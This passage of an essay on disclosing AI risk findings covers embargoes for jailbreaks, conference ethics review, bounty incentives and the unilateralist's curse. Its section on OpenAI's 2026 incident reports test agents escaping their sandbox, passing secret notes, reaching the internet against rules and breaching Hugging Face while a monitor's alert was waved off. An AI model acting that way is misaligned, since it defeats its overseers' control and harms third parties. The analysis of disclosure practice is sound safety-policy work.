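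| OpenAI | No fixed time | May publish without consent | Case by case |

OpenAI's approach is easier on overworked volunteers, but it puts little pressure on slow vendors, and outsiders can't predict when OpenAI will stop waiting and publish. Anthropic's approach is more predictable, but it will soon face a hard test because maintainers are already far behind.

The best figures come from Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the vulnerabilities its models have found in open-source software since November 2025. These were the counts on 2 November 2026.

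| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The number of people available to do the work limits the pace of nearly every stage. The outside firms had checked about one in six candidates and confirmed 94% of those, so thousands of the unchecked ones are probably real. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company cannot validate findings fast enough. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for them that way.

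Anthropic is reporting vulnerabilities faster than maintainers are patching them. By 22 May, it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 patches, according to figures passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Over the next five months or so, it reported about 3,500 more, while maintainers patched about 530. The share patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no new ones.

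That estimate is too gloomy in some ways, since patches lag behind reports, maintainers may fix bugs without telling Anthropic, and some reports don't need a fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more sceptical about the findings themselves. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with about 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. It is unclear why 217 is so much lower than 629. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities.

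VulnCheck also linked 442 CVE entries to Anthropic and knew of attacks on only two. That could mean attackers rarely find the same bugs, that most of the bugs aren't worth attacking, or that nobody has noticed the attacks. If the first explanation is right, a 30-day deadline is probably too short for many of these bugs.

In November, Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days to deal with high- and critical-severity reports that had passed the old 90-day limit, after which it will publish them. It tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending many reports, and includes a suggested patch where it can. Those measures may matter more than the length of the deadline. A deadline can push a company to assign engineers it had kept on other work, but two volunteers with a hundred reports still won't have enough time. A finder with very capable models could reasonably treat writing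 and testing a fix as part of reporting the bug.

### Dates for AI risk findings

Some of the reasoning behind these policies applies to jailbreaks, although nobody wrote them with jailbreaks in mind. The right publication date depends on who can act during the embargo and what the finder plans to publish when it ends.

For a jailbreak that works on several hosted models, it seems reasonable to publish about 30 days after a single starting date. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to block the technique that Amazon reported, though it was under unusual pressure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third party to tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool from Longpre and colleagues, can already send one report to several developers and to CERT. Without a common starting date, each company picks its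 own, as the four developers that Irregular warned in July did.

Anyone can read PHP's patches, but a developer can add a filter to a hosted model without publishing any code. Each company can therefore protect its users as soon as its fix is ready, as long as it doesn't describe the fix while the others are still working on theirs.

The harder case is when one developer has done nothing by day 30. Publishing a weapons-related jailbreak would be reckless, but the finder could list the models that failed and the developers that have confirmed a fix. A company would be embarrassed to be the only one listed without a fix. CERT/CC's 45-day rule could provide a default for this kind of notice, and the finder could use its exception for especially serious threats to withhold the method.

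The model of rediscovery also needs adjusting, because an attacker can use any jailbreak that does the same job as the undisclosed one. Universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 are so easy to find that a long embargo on any one of them would achieve very little. One that worked on Fable 5, where Timm and colleagues found none, would be worth keeping secret for much longer, at least until somebody showed that others were easy to find.

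Findings about an open-weight model should have two publication dates, one for announcing that its safeguards fail and a later one for the method of bypassing them. A few weeks' notice before the announcement should be enough for the companies that host the model. The finder could then withhold the method for as long as it gives attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere. The most useful deadline falls before release, when the developer has the only copy of the weights and can still postpone publishing them if a tester reports a serious jailbreak.

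When no patch removes a dangerous capability, such as real uplift towards a biological weapon, the publication date should not depend on a fix. Software policies allow extra time for difficult repairs, as Project Zero did for Spectre and Meltdown, on the assumption that a repair or at least a workaround will eventually arrive. The developer of an AI model can restrict access to it within days, and governments and rival developers need the news immediately so that they can test other models. An embargo of perhaps two weeks would let them do the most urgent work. The finder or developer could then publish the result of the trial without the instructions that the model gave.

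Those instructions might have to stay secret indefinitely, but somebody should still have to justify the secrecy from time to time. A finder and a developer could agree on a date to review the decision instead of a date to publish. Independent experts would then decide, say every six months, whether some of the withheld material had become harmless or was already public. If they kept it secret, they would have to say so publicly.

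Anthropic's ledger makes long secrecy easier to check. For each software vulnerability Anthropic has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details. Nobody can realistically work out the details from the hash, but once they are public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches. A researcher who reports a jailbreak could publish a hash of the report the same day. If the developer later denied having received the report, or claimed to have found the problem first, the researcher could show the original to an independent expert, who could check it against the hash without making it public.

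A hash proves only that the text existed by the time the hash appeared, not that its claims are true or that anyone sent it to the developer. The date also has to come from someone other than the interested party. Anthropic notes that the dates in its ledger come from its own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared there, so a researcher would do better to post the hash somewhere that records the time independently.

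## Deciding what to publish at a conference

A finder who wants an audience usually submits the finding to a conference, where reviewers decide whether to accept it. They mostly check that the work is new and correct, that the study itself hurt nobody, and that the vendor knows about the problem. They could also reject a finding because it is dangerous to publish, but they seldom consider whether the knowledge should spread.

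### What five conferences require

Black Hat (2026) required applicants for its December 2026 London event to say whether they were disclosing a new vulnerability and, if so, to describe it and its potential impact. They could also say when they had told the vendor and whether a patch existed. Black Hat told applicants that it "strongly supports" coordinated disclosure, but did not make this a condition of speaking. Anyone releasing a tool had to describe what it could do, but did not have to say how criminals might use it. Applicants also had to list three things the audience would learn, guided by questions such as "What technique can they deploy?"

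This form does not suit jailbreaks well. Several developers say jailbreaks are not vulnerabilities, so an applicant could reasonably answer "no" to the question about new vulnerabilities and skip the question about telling the vendor.

Experienced security professionals review submissions to Black Hat. According to its *Briefings Call for Papers* (2021), nearly 70 reviewers judged submissions on uniqueness, expertise and accuracy. In 2026 they had thousands of submissions to assess for authenticity and relevance, SiliconANGLE reported. Under the 2021 terms, speakers who plagiarized or gave a blatant sales pitch could lose their fee and any future invitation. Black Hat could also withdraw an accepted talk without giving a reason, so it could have cancelled one that looked too dangerous, but it had no rule for when to do so.

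DEF CON's review is more informal and argumentative. In *A Look Into the DEF CON CFP Review Board*, Highwiz (2018) described a board of 16 general reviewers, six specialists and two staff members, who could see each other's votes and usually the applicant's name. A general reviewer spent about 280 unpaid hours reviewing. The reviewers often asked whether a talk was "right for DEF CON", meaning suited to a hacker audience. One of them, known as Jericho, advised the others on vulnerability disclosure. Highwiz did not mention any test of whether a talk might help criminals, though the board may have discussed this informally, and its practice may have changed since.

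Groups that run their own programmes inside DEF CON can be stricter. MEACS's *Call for Speakers* for the 2026 convention required responsible disclosure and barred material under an NDA or embargo that speakers could not clear in time. Under that rule, a participant in Anthropic's biological bounty could not describe a jailbreak from the bounty programme without the company's consent.

Academic conferences have more formal rules. Researchers submit papers without their names, and a programme committee of other researchers reviews them. IEEE's 2027 Symposium on Security and Privacy has the firmest rule about vendors, which requires researchers to disclose vulnerabilities to them by the deadline for answering reviewers' questions, unless the chairs allow longer in an exceptional case. Researchers who present new attacks or tools should also discuss in detail how people could use them for harm.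 When reviewers flag a paper, a research ethics committee checks it and can recommend rejection.

USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) asks reviewers for the 2027 USENIX Security Symposium to evaluate the ethics of both the research and its implications, and allows the conference to reject papers on ethical grounds. USENIX has also appointed an ethics committee with its own chair.

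NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has authors complete a checklist. In 2025, they had to say whether their paper discussed possible harm to society, and whether they had put safeguards on any model or dataset with a high risk of misuse. They could answer "no" and give a reason. The checklist had no question about warning a model's developer. NeurIPS also refused research whose primary goal was to make weapons more lethal, a rare example of a conference ruling out a kind of knowledge altogether. Because that rule depends on the research's goal, it would not cover a paper that exposed a weapons-related jailbreak in order to get it fixed.

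| Conference | Who reviews | Telling the vendor | Possible misuse | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hat (2026 form, 2021 terms) | A board of security professionals | Applicants can give dates and patch status | No direct question | Withdrawal of the talk for any reason; loss of fee and future invitations for plagiarism or sales pitches |
| DEF CON (2018 account) | Volunteer hackers, with specialists | Informal advice from one reviewer | No stated rule | Rejection |
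| USENIX Security 2027 | Programme committee and ethics committee | No deadline in the call | Reviewers judge the implications; authors need not write about ethics | Rejection |
| IEEE Security and Privacy 2027 | Programme committee; ethics committee for flagged papers | Required by the rebuttal deadline | Authors of new attacks and tools should discuss it | Rejection, then a year's wait before resubmitting |
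| NeurIPS 2025 | Programme committee; ethics reviewers for flagged papers | No question | Authors report whether they discussed harms and added safeguards | Rejection, immediate if the checklist is missing |

### How an experiment on Linux changed academic review

IEEE refers its authors to the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. The report adapts the ethics of medical and behavioural research to computing and has four principles. For researchers studying a botnet, a network of computers that criminals have hijacked, respect for persons means considering the computers' owners, who never agreed to take part. Beneficence means weighing likely benefits against harms and reducing the harms, for instance by not crashing anyone's machine. Justice means that one group should not bear all the risk while another gets the benefit. Respect for law and public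 interest means obeying the law and being open about the research.

Few authors had to think hard about these principles until 2020, when Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip vulnerabilities into the Linux kernel by sending its maintainers small fixes that looked helpful. They called these "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a change to a project's code). They sent a handful from email accounts under false names, and said they had warned the maintainers before anyone could add a harmful one to Linux. They did not ask the maintainers for consent. They also did not consult the university's ethics board beforehand, because they did not think they were studying people, and the board later agreed. IEEE's symposium accepted the paper for 2021.

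In April 2021 another member of the same research group submitted patches that the maintainers considered useless. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suspected another experiment and blocked contributions from the entire University of Minnesota. Kernel developers then reviewed more than 400 earlier patches from the university and found most sound. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew the paper. Leading security conferences responded by creating ethics committees, and IEEE has had one since 2022.

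The maintainers had good reason to be angry. The researchers had deceived them and wasted their time, and an ethics committee would probably have caught this. But the paper also explained how to get malicious code into software that runs much of the internet, and far fewer people objected to that. In 2024 a programmer discovered a real attack of this kind. Someone had spent more than two years earning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, and had then planted a backdoor. Nobody has shown that the Minnesota paper helped the attacker, and maintainers could have learned from its warning. Still, the reform that followed was mainly about how researchers treat the people they study.

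Conferences are still working out how much discussion of ethics to require in papers. USENIX (2025) made it compulsory for its 2026 symposium and rejected papers that lacked it without reading them. For 2027 it only encourages authors to include it. USENIX now expects most papers to need little ethical analysis, and wants authors and reviewers to save their effort for new or substantial risks. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, describes mixed reactions among security researchers to compulsory ethics sections.

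That is sensible if the compulsory sections were mostly boilerplate, but it now leaves authors to decide whether their work is risky enough to discuss. Wu and Lu had sincerely thought theirs was not research on people. Reviewers can ask for more information, but only if they notice the problem first.

### Harm from publishing

Some academic guidance covers harm from publication. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) warns that a paper may help malicious actors by disclosing tools, methods or vulnerabilities. In its 2025 guidelines, USENIX encouraged authors to consider everyone their work might affect, including people harmed by its publication. The Menlo Report's principle of beneficence can cover the victims of a future attack.

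The firm requirements are narrower. Suppose a researcher uses their own account to find a jailbreak that makes a hosted model help with biological weapons. The study has no human participants and disrupts nobody's computer, and the researcher tells the developer well before IEEE's deadline. The paper meets almost every requirement that reviewers can check. To reject it, they would have to argue that publishing it was too dangerous, but security researchers are poorly placed to judge whether the model's answers would help someone make a weapon.

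USENIX reviewers also judge papers on originality and scientific rigour, which gives authors a reason to explain their technique fully. Reporting that a safeguard failed without giving the method might be more responsible, but reviewers would find such a paper hard to assess and could easily reject it.

USENIX offers a partial solution. Authors normally have to release their code and data, but they can withhold material because of "adversarial risk" and still show it to reviewers in confidence. For a jailbreak paper, this exception could cover the exact prompts and the harmful answers, but not the paper's description of the technique, which can also be dangerous. Authors can also ask USENIX to hold back an accepted paper until the symposium opens, which would delay the first round of 2027 papers by almost seven months.

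Review also lets more people see the finding early. Applications for Black Hat's London event closed 20 weeks before it began, and anyone with a new vulnerability had to include the technical details. Black Hat's reviewers signed NDAs under the 2021 terms, which is probably enough protection for an ordinary vulnerability. For a weapons-related jailbreak, it would be safer to send reviewers a redacted account, with a statement from the developer or a government tester confirming that the attack worked.

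### When a vendor tries to stop a talk

Vendors have sometimes objected to talks that reviewers had already accepted. In July 2005, Michael Lynn of the security company Internet Security Systems (ISS) was due to speak at Black Hat about Cisco's routers, which carried much of the internet's traffic. Many people believed an attacker could crash a Cisco router but could not realistically take control of it. Lynn had found a way to take control. Cisco had already fixed the particular vulnerability he used, but many customers had not installed the new software.

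Shortly before the conference, Cisco and ISS decided to cancel the talk. Workers cut Lynn's slides out of the printed conference books, and Black Hat replaced the CDs that contained them. Lynn was supposed to speak about something else instead, but he resigned from ISS, began the substitute talk and then switched to the original. He demonstrated the attack but left out details that others would have needed to repeat it.

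The two companies went to court the same day. Lynn settled within about a day, agreeing to hand over his material and never discuss it again. But hundreds of people had heard the talk, and copies of the slides appeared online. ISS's lawyers sent letters to websites that hosted the slides, which gave the story more publicity.

Cisco had a real concern, since customers with old software were exposed. Lynn's decision to omit details probably protected them more than the court case did. He made that decision alone, with no further involvement from the reviewers, against his employer's wishes and after the conference had agreed to drop the subject.

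Speakers now have more help with legal threats. Black Hat's 2021 call for submissions referred them to EFF, the digital rights group, for free advice, and EFF offered the same help before the 2026 event. If a speaker had signed the NDA for an AI developer's bounty, the developer would have a stronger legal position than Cisco did. It might not need to go to court if the conference could cancel the talk without explanation.

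### What happened when biologists asked for redaction

Biologists have openly debated whether to publish a dangerous result. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers often use ferrets as a stand-in for humans. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

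The US government, which had funded the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board could not enforce this. The journals agreed to wait, but *Science* wanted a plan for getting the missing details to scientists who needed them.

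Nobody had a plan ready for sharing the full papers with only selected scientists. Laboratories in many countries monitored bird flu, and some of their scientists might have used the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Someone would have had to decide which of them could see the full papers and deal with export and public records laws. In February 2012, participants at a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

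The board met again in March to consider revised manuscripts and new information about the risks and benefits. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to favour publication. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government before he could send the final version to *Science*. Both papers came out by the end of June.

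The board had at least asked whether the knowledge should spread, but it asked very late. The experiments were finished, Fouchier had announced his result at a conference, and editors and reviewers had copies of the papers. By then the government could no longer ask the more useful question of whether to fund the work.

Redaction should be easier for many AI risk findings than for flu research, where surveillance laboratories worldwide might have had a use for the details. Only a model's developer, a few competitors and some government testers need the full method behind a weapons-related jailbreak. A finder can contact most of them directly and publish only the result, which is enough for everyone else.

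### When the developer decides

AI developers often publish without any outside review. OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 with a paper on its own website. The company at first released only the smallest of four versions, saying people might use the larger ones to produce fake news, spam or abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

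OpenAI used the delay to study the risk. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, readers gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the score for the next largest version. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have worked, or criminals may have had little use for a model whose text soon became incoherent. The two students from Brown University had published their own version by then, so holding back the original any longer would have achieved little. No conference committee took part in any of these decisions.

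Seven years later OpenAI went to a hacker conference to explain a failure of its own. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, they escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlighted the embarrassing way OpenAI learned of its role. It had asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials, and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

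On 5 August two OpenAI employees, Michael Dalton and Eric Wallace, gave a forty-minute talk at Black Hat about the incident, according to noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026*. Willison called it a "last-minute" presentation. The intrusion had ended only about three weeks earlier, so Black Hat must have made room for the talk outside its normal process.

The talk showed that the trouble had started well before July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that on 26 May a model had exploited a vulnerability in Artifactory, JFrog's file store, which OpenAI used in its test environment. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) described how the agents had worked together before the attack. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Dalton also argued that improvements in models should help defenders more than attackers,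 and called the alternative "an unsustainable position".

OpenAI did fairly well by the usual standards of coordinated disclosure. It had reported a vulnerability in Artifactory to JFrog on 6 July, 30 days before the talk, and Hugging Face already knew about the intrusion. OpenAI could have published only a short statement, but it sent two people who knew the details to speak to an audience of security professionals. It said it wanted to share the lessons with the wider community, though it also had an obvious interest in publicizing its own account.

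OpenAI still chose what to present. As noze points out, the talk was a reconstruction by one of the parties involved. A conference reviewer can question such an account but cannot go through OpenAI's logs. Published accounts differ even on the number of victims. Cybersecurity Dive referred to breaches at Hugging Face and two other organisations, while OpenAI's report describes exploitation of Hugging Face and one other service. They may have counted differently.

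The technical report OpenAI published after the talk contains some unflattering details. Around 26 May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also says that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the models' behaviour and will publish their own findings. Their work is a better check on OpenAI's account than anything Black Hat could have done in three weeks.

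### Whether a rejection matters

The main objection to relying on conference review is that authors can post a rejected paper online the same day, and many post theirs before the decision. USENIX allows authors to post a preprint, give talks and disclose vulnerabilities publicly during review. IEEE also allows preprints but asks authors not to advertise their results widely. In the first round for USENIX's 2027 symposium, the decision came 100 days after the submission deadline. If a committee rejected a paper as too dangerous in December, attackers could already have read it in August.

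The Minnesota paper had the same problem, because copies were already online when Wu and Lu withdrew it. If a method works, it makes no difference to an attacker where the paper appeared.

Defenders of conference review can reply that it influences researchers before they publish. Papers at leading conferences help people get jobs and promotions, and a doctoral student who has to wait a year to resubmit to IEEE may lose much of their early career momentum. Academics who hope to publish at these conferences therefore have a strong reason to tell the vendor in time. This is probably the best argument for such rules, although nobody seems to have measured how often they change what researchers do.

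Researchers may also show restraint when no conference requires it. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues posted *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which described an automated way to create jailbreaks. They shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing the method and the code, arguing that any determined team could have discovered the method. So machine learning researchers were by then expected to warn vendors, but they did not usually withhold their methods.

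Many people who find jailbreaks are also not motivated by academic prestige. Someone who posts them on X under a pseudonym does not need a paper at an IEEE conference. Black Hat and DEF CON speakers care about reputation, but they can gain it by demonstrating a spectacular attack. Developers publish most of their safety results on their own websites, on dates that suit their product launches.

Conferences could make better use of their influence by acting earlier. IEEE already makes authors complete an ethics field when they register a paper. It could also ask anyone with a dangerous AI risk finding to state which details they will withhold, and to leave those details out of any preprint. Reviewers could then reject a paper if its authors broke that commitment by posting the full method online. A conference that did this alone would lose some papers to its competitors, so the rule would work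 much better if USENIX, IEEE and NeurIPS adopted it together.

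## Where hackers' incentives and catastrophic risk diverge

Hackers worked out their disclosure norms by trial and error. After the Slammer worm, for instance, companies could clean up their machines, and David Litchfield could change his mind about publishing exploit code. But a single misjudged publication could lead to an engineered pandemic that kills millions of people, and if an AI system escaped its operators' control, they might not get a second try. So the incentives that work fairly well for software need checking before anyone relies on them for catastrophic risks.

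### Credit

Hackers work largely for reputation, which requires an audience. In DEF CON's almanack, Adam Shostack wrote that the community expects proof of extraordinary claims, and added, "We also enjoy a good show, especially while we're in Las Vegas."

A speaker can give an impressive demonstration of an attack on ordinary software even after the vendor has fixed the flaw. But the most impressive part of a weapons-related jailbreak is the model's answer, which stays dangerous after the developer has fixed the model. A careful speaker would have to black out most of the slide and ask the audience to trust an expert's account of what was hidden.

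Researchers who want credit also have a reason to publish quickly. Specialists may need weeks to check whether a model's biology is correct, and a researcher who waits for them may see someone else post a similar jailbreak first. Researchers could prove they found it first by publishing a hash of the report, as Anthropic does for software bugs, but a hash brings little public recognition.

The wish for credit probably affects which problems people study, too. A jailbreak can be shown in a screenshot, while evidence that a model sabotages its operators' work might be a slightly raised failure rate over hundreds of runs, which takes much longer to collect and makes for a dull talk. Curiosity has a similar effect. Shostack noted that hackers often do for fun what a consultant would charge tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to do. This gives the public a lot of free testing, but mostly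 of things that hackers enjoy testing.

### Working demonstrations

Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, wrote in the almanack's foreword that hackers insist on discoveries that others can test, or, "as some would put it, POC or GTFO". POC stands for "proof of concept", and GTFO is a vulgar way of telling someone to leave.

This rule discourages exaggeration and makes it harder for vendors to deny a problem. In software, researchers can also usually produce proof safely, by breaking into their own computers and making them do something harmless, such as open a calculator.

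A researcher can easily show that a jailbroken model answered a question about making a weapon, but proving that the answer could help someone make one is much harder. Checking that the answer is correct takes an expert and perhaps a laboratory, and proving beyond doubt that it would work means making the weapon. A responsible researcher will stop well before that, so a sceptic can fairly say that the claim is unproven.

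Researchers can sometimes demonstrate a danger with a harmless substitute. At DEF CON in 2024, a medical device tester known as v3ga described a mock attack that turned a hospital cleaning device into a fire hazard. The danger was clear without a real fire. Biologists can similarly use harmless organisms, but people can still dispute whether the results would hold for a dangerous one.

Loss of control is hard to demonstrate for a different reason. Only an attack on real people would be fully convincing. Researchers can test whether a model attacks people in a simulation, but if it does, a sceptic can say the model had detected that the people weren't real.

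### Payment

Bounties favour failures that are easy to find and demonstrate. AI Village had to stop paying $50 for single jailbreaks after one day of its 2024 exercise because people could produce them so easily.

Larger bounties can also draw researchers away from risks that bounties don't cover. A researcher with a free month who thinks they have a one-in-five chance of winning Anthropic's $35,000 reward for a biological jailbreak would expect to earn $7,000 on average from trying. Spending the month testing whether the model misleads its operators when nobody is attacking it might earn nothing, since existing bounties mostly pay for attacks. A proper uplift trial would probably cost more than any of these bounties pays.

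Companies also tend to pay according to what they could lose. Account theft drives away customers, so a company has good reason to pay for bugs that allow it. A catastrophe could cost the public far more than the company is worth, but the company can lose only what it has. Even a sensible, self-interested developer would therefore offer too little for the findings that matter most to the public. This may help explain why OpenAI pays much more for the best security bugs than for biological jailbreaks, though competition from other buyers may also raise the price of security bugs.

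### Distrust of secrecy

Jeff Moss, DEF CON's founder, ended the almanack with a defence of openness. He wrote that hackers want the knowledge people need to create things to be "open, free, and easily accessible to all", and that he had seen more attempts this century to keep knowledge from the public. Moss was mainly discussing the internet, and nothing he wrote suggests that he wants instructions for making a pathogen to be put online. Still, people who learned to distrust secrecy because vendors hid their vulnerabilities may also distrust it on other subjects.

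The almanack's featured talks from 2024 include "Eradicating Hepatitis C with BioTerrorism", which Mixæl Swan Laufer gave for the Four Thieves Vinegar Collective. The collective wants people to be able to make their own medicines. It says federal officials call this way of saving lives bioterrorism, and it replies, "So Be It." Laufer said that a course of one hepatitis C drug cost $84,000 to buy but about $300 to make with home-built equipment. By his figures, 50 million people have the disease and a quarter of a million die of it every year.

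The case for openness is fairly strong for this drug, because many patients cannot afford the commercial version and a bad batch harms only the people who take it. That harm could be serious, though, and Laufer's price leaves out the cost of the checks that a manufacturer has to make.

Laufer also said that anybody could make most medicines at home. If cheap equipment and software really let untrained people do serious chemistry, they might not make only medicines. The almanack's editors recognised this and asked how to promote the freedom to experiment without enabling crime or bioterrorism, but they did not offer much of an answer.

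The talk's title suggests another problem. If officials really call home-made hepatitis pills bioterrorism, hackers have good reason to stop taking the word seriously. They may then dismiss a warning about an actual pathogen, a mistake that a patch couldn't undo.

### Information hazards and the unilateralist's curse

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "information hazard", distinguished several kinds. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing people's attention to something they could already have found.

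A single jailbreak can create three kinds of information hazard. The model's instructions for making a weapon are a data hazard, a one-sentence description of how the jailbreak works is an idea hazard, and the news that a particular model has failed is an attention hazard. Redacting the model's answers removes only the data hazard. Someone still has to judge whether publication is worthwhile, which is more likely if only the attention hazard remains.

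When several people have the same finding, any one of them can decide for everybody by releasing it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) considered groups in which each member can do something that significantly affects the others, and all of them want what is best for the group. They showed that if each member relies on their own judgement, somebody will act more often than is best.

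Suppose ten researchers independently find the same dangerous jailbreak, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. For *n* researchers who each have a probability *p* of making this mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| People with the finding | Each has a 1% chance of wrongly publishing | Each has a 10% chance | Each has a 20% chance |
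|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 89% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% | 99% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

To keep the chance that at least one of the ten publishes by mistake at 10%, each would have to be wrong only about 1% of the time. Credit and payment make this harder. Bostrom and his co-authors assumed that everyone cares only about the common good, but a researcher who also wants recognition will find the arguments for publishing a little more persuasive. If that raises each person's chance of a mistake from 10% to 20%, the group's chance rises from 65% to 89%.

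The person who publishes is also likely to be the one who has most underestimated the danger. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder may have overpaid, since everyone else valued the item less. Suppose publication would do 128 units of net harm, and ten researchers' estimates of its effect follow a bell curve around the truth with a standard deviation of 100 units. Each researcher has about a 10% chance of wrongly expecting a net benefit. The most optimistic of the ten will, on average, expect a net benefit of about 26 units.

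These figures assume that the researchers make their mistakes independently. If the same evidence misled them all, the risk would be closer to 10%. With independent mistakes, requiring six votes out of ten to publish would reduce the chance of wrongly publishing to about 1 in 7,000. But people who find the same jailbreak usually don't know about each other, and looking for the others would mean telling more people about it.

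The published version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), argues that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. It also concedes that the principle might not have worked well in the past, because dissidents and mavericks began much of what people now consider progress. One of its examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War.

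*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on a discussion forum, gives this concession more weight. It argues that dissenters already face plenty of pressure, including loyalty to friends, lawsuits and prison, so adding a rule in favour of conformity would mostly slow progress. It accepts that weapons technology calls for more caution, but argues that those dangers are widely understood and that well-meaning individuals are a minor part of the problem.

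That may be true of nuclear weapons, but it is less convincing for jailbreaks. Someone who is good at getting past a model's filters may not know whether the biological information they block is dangerous, and could easily publish something harmful with good intentions.

The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If any one of ten people can block a useful publication, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, there is a 65% chance that the public never sees it. A non-disclosure agreement gives the developer a veto, and the developer has its own reasons to use it. The curse is therefore an argument against letting one person or company decide alone, either to publish or to keep quiet.

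Hackers tend to admire people who act alone. Vangelis Stykas, one of the almanack's heroes, broke into the control panels of ransomware gangs, gave decryption keys to victims, and stopped four companies from being held to ransom. The editors wrote that it was time to reconsider the general reluctance about vigilantes, but admitted that a company that hacked back at an attacker might hit a foreign state by mistake and start a war. Stykas seems to have done a lot of good, but encouraging anyone who feels confident enough to do the same would also attract people whose confidence is misplaced.

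### The hackers' reply

One good answer hackers have to some of this is that attackers often know about a weakness already. In 2022 the security researcher Sam Curry discovered that someone had hacked his home modem. When he investigated, he found weaknesses that could have let an attacker change the settings on potentially millions of modems. The intruder may not have used those weaknesses, but had evidently found some way in before Curry started looking.

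Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that some former members of Boko Haram, which reportedly trains its people in jailbreaking, said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Researchers' silence won't stop such a group from searching for jailbreaks. But the group may not be able to make a biological weapon, and a published method might supply the part it could not work out. So the hackers' argument is weaker for jailbreaks that are hard to find than for easy ones.

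Hackers also argue that secrecy protects negligent companies. At DEF CON, v3ga complained that the US Food and Drug Administration had accepted a medical device even though he had reported a critical flaw in it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers' safety practices. In summer 2026 it gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. Developers like to boast that their models have withstood outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing.

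This is a strong reason to publish that a model failed, although publicity doesn't always lead to a fix. Bill Demirkapi, an independent researcher, found more than 66,000 abandoned web domains that attackers could hijack to impersonate real businesses. The underlying problem had been public since 2015, but cloud providers still had not built in protection against it.

Defenders may also need the details. Vladyslav Zubkov and Martin Strohmeier found more than sixty Bluetooth vulnerabilities across 22 cars and released a free tool so that others could run the same tests. The signatories of the open letter about Fable 5 complained that the government had taken a useful tool away from defenders.

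How far this applies to AI depends on the finding. Few defenders need the details of a weapons-related jailbreak, but everyone who runs AI agents could benefit from knowing how an agent deceived its operators. The hackers' preference for openness is mostly right for evidence about loss of control.

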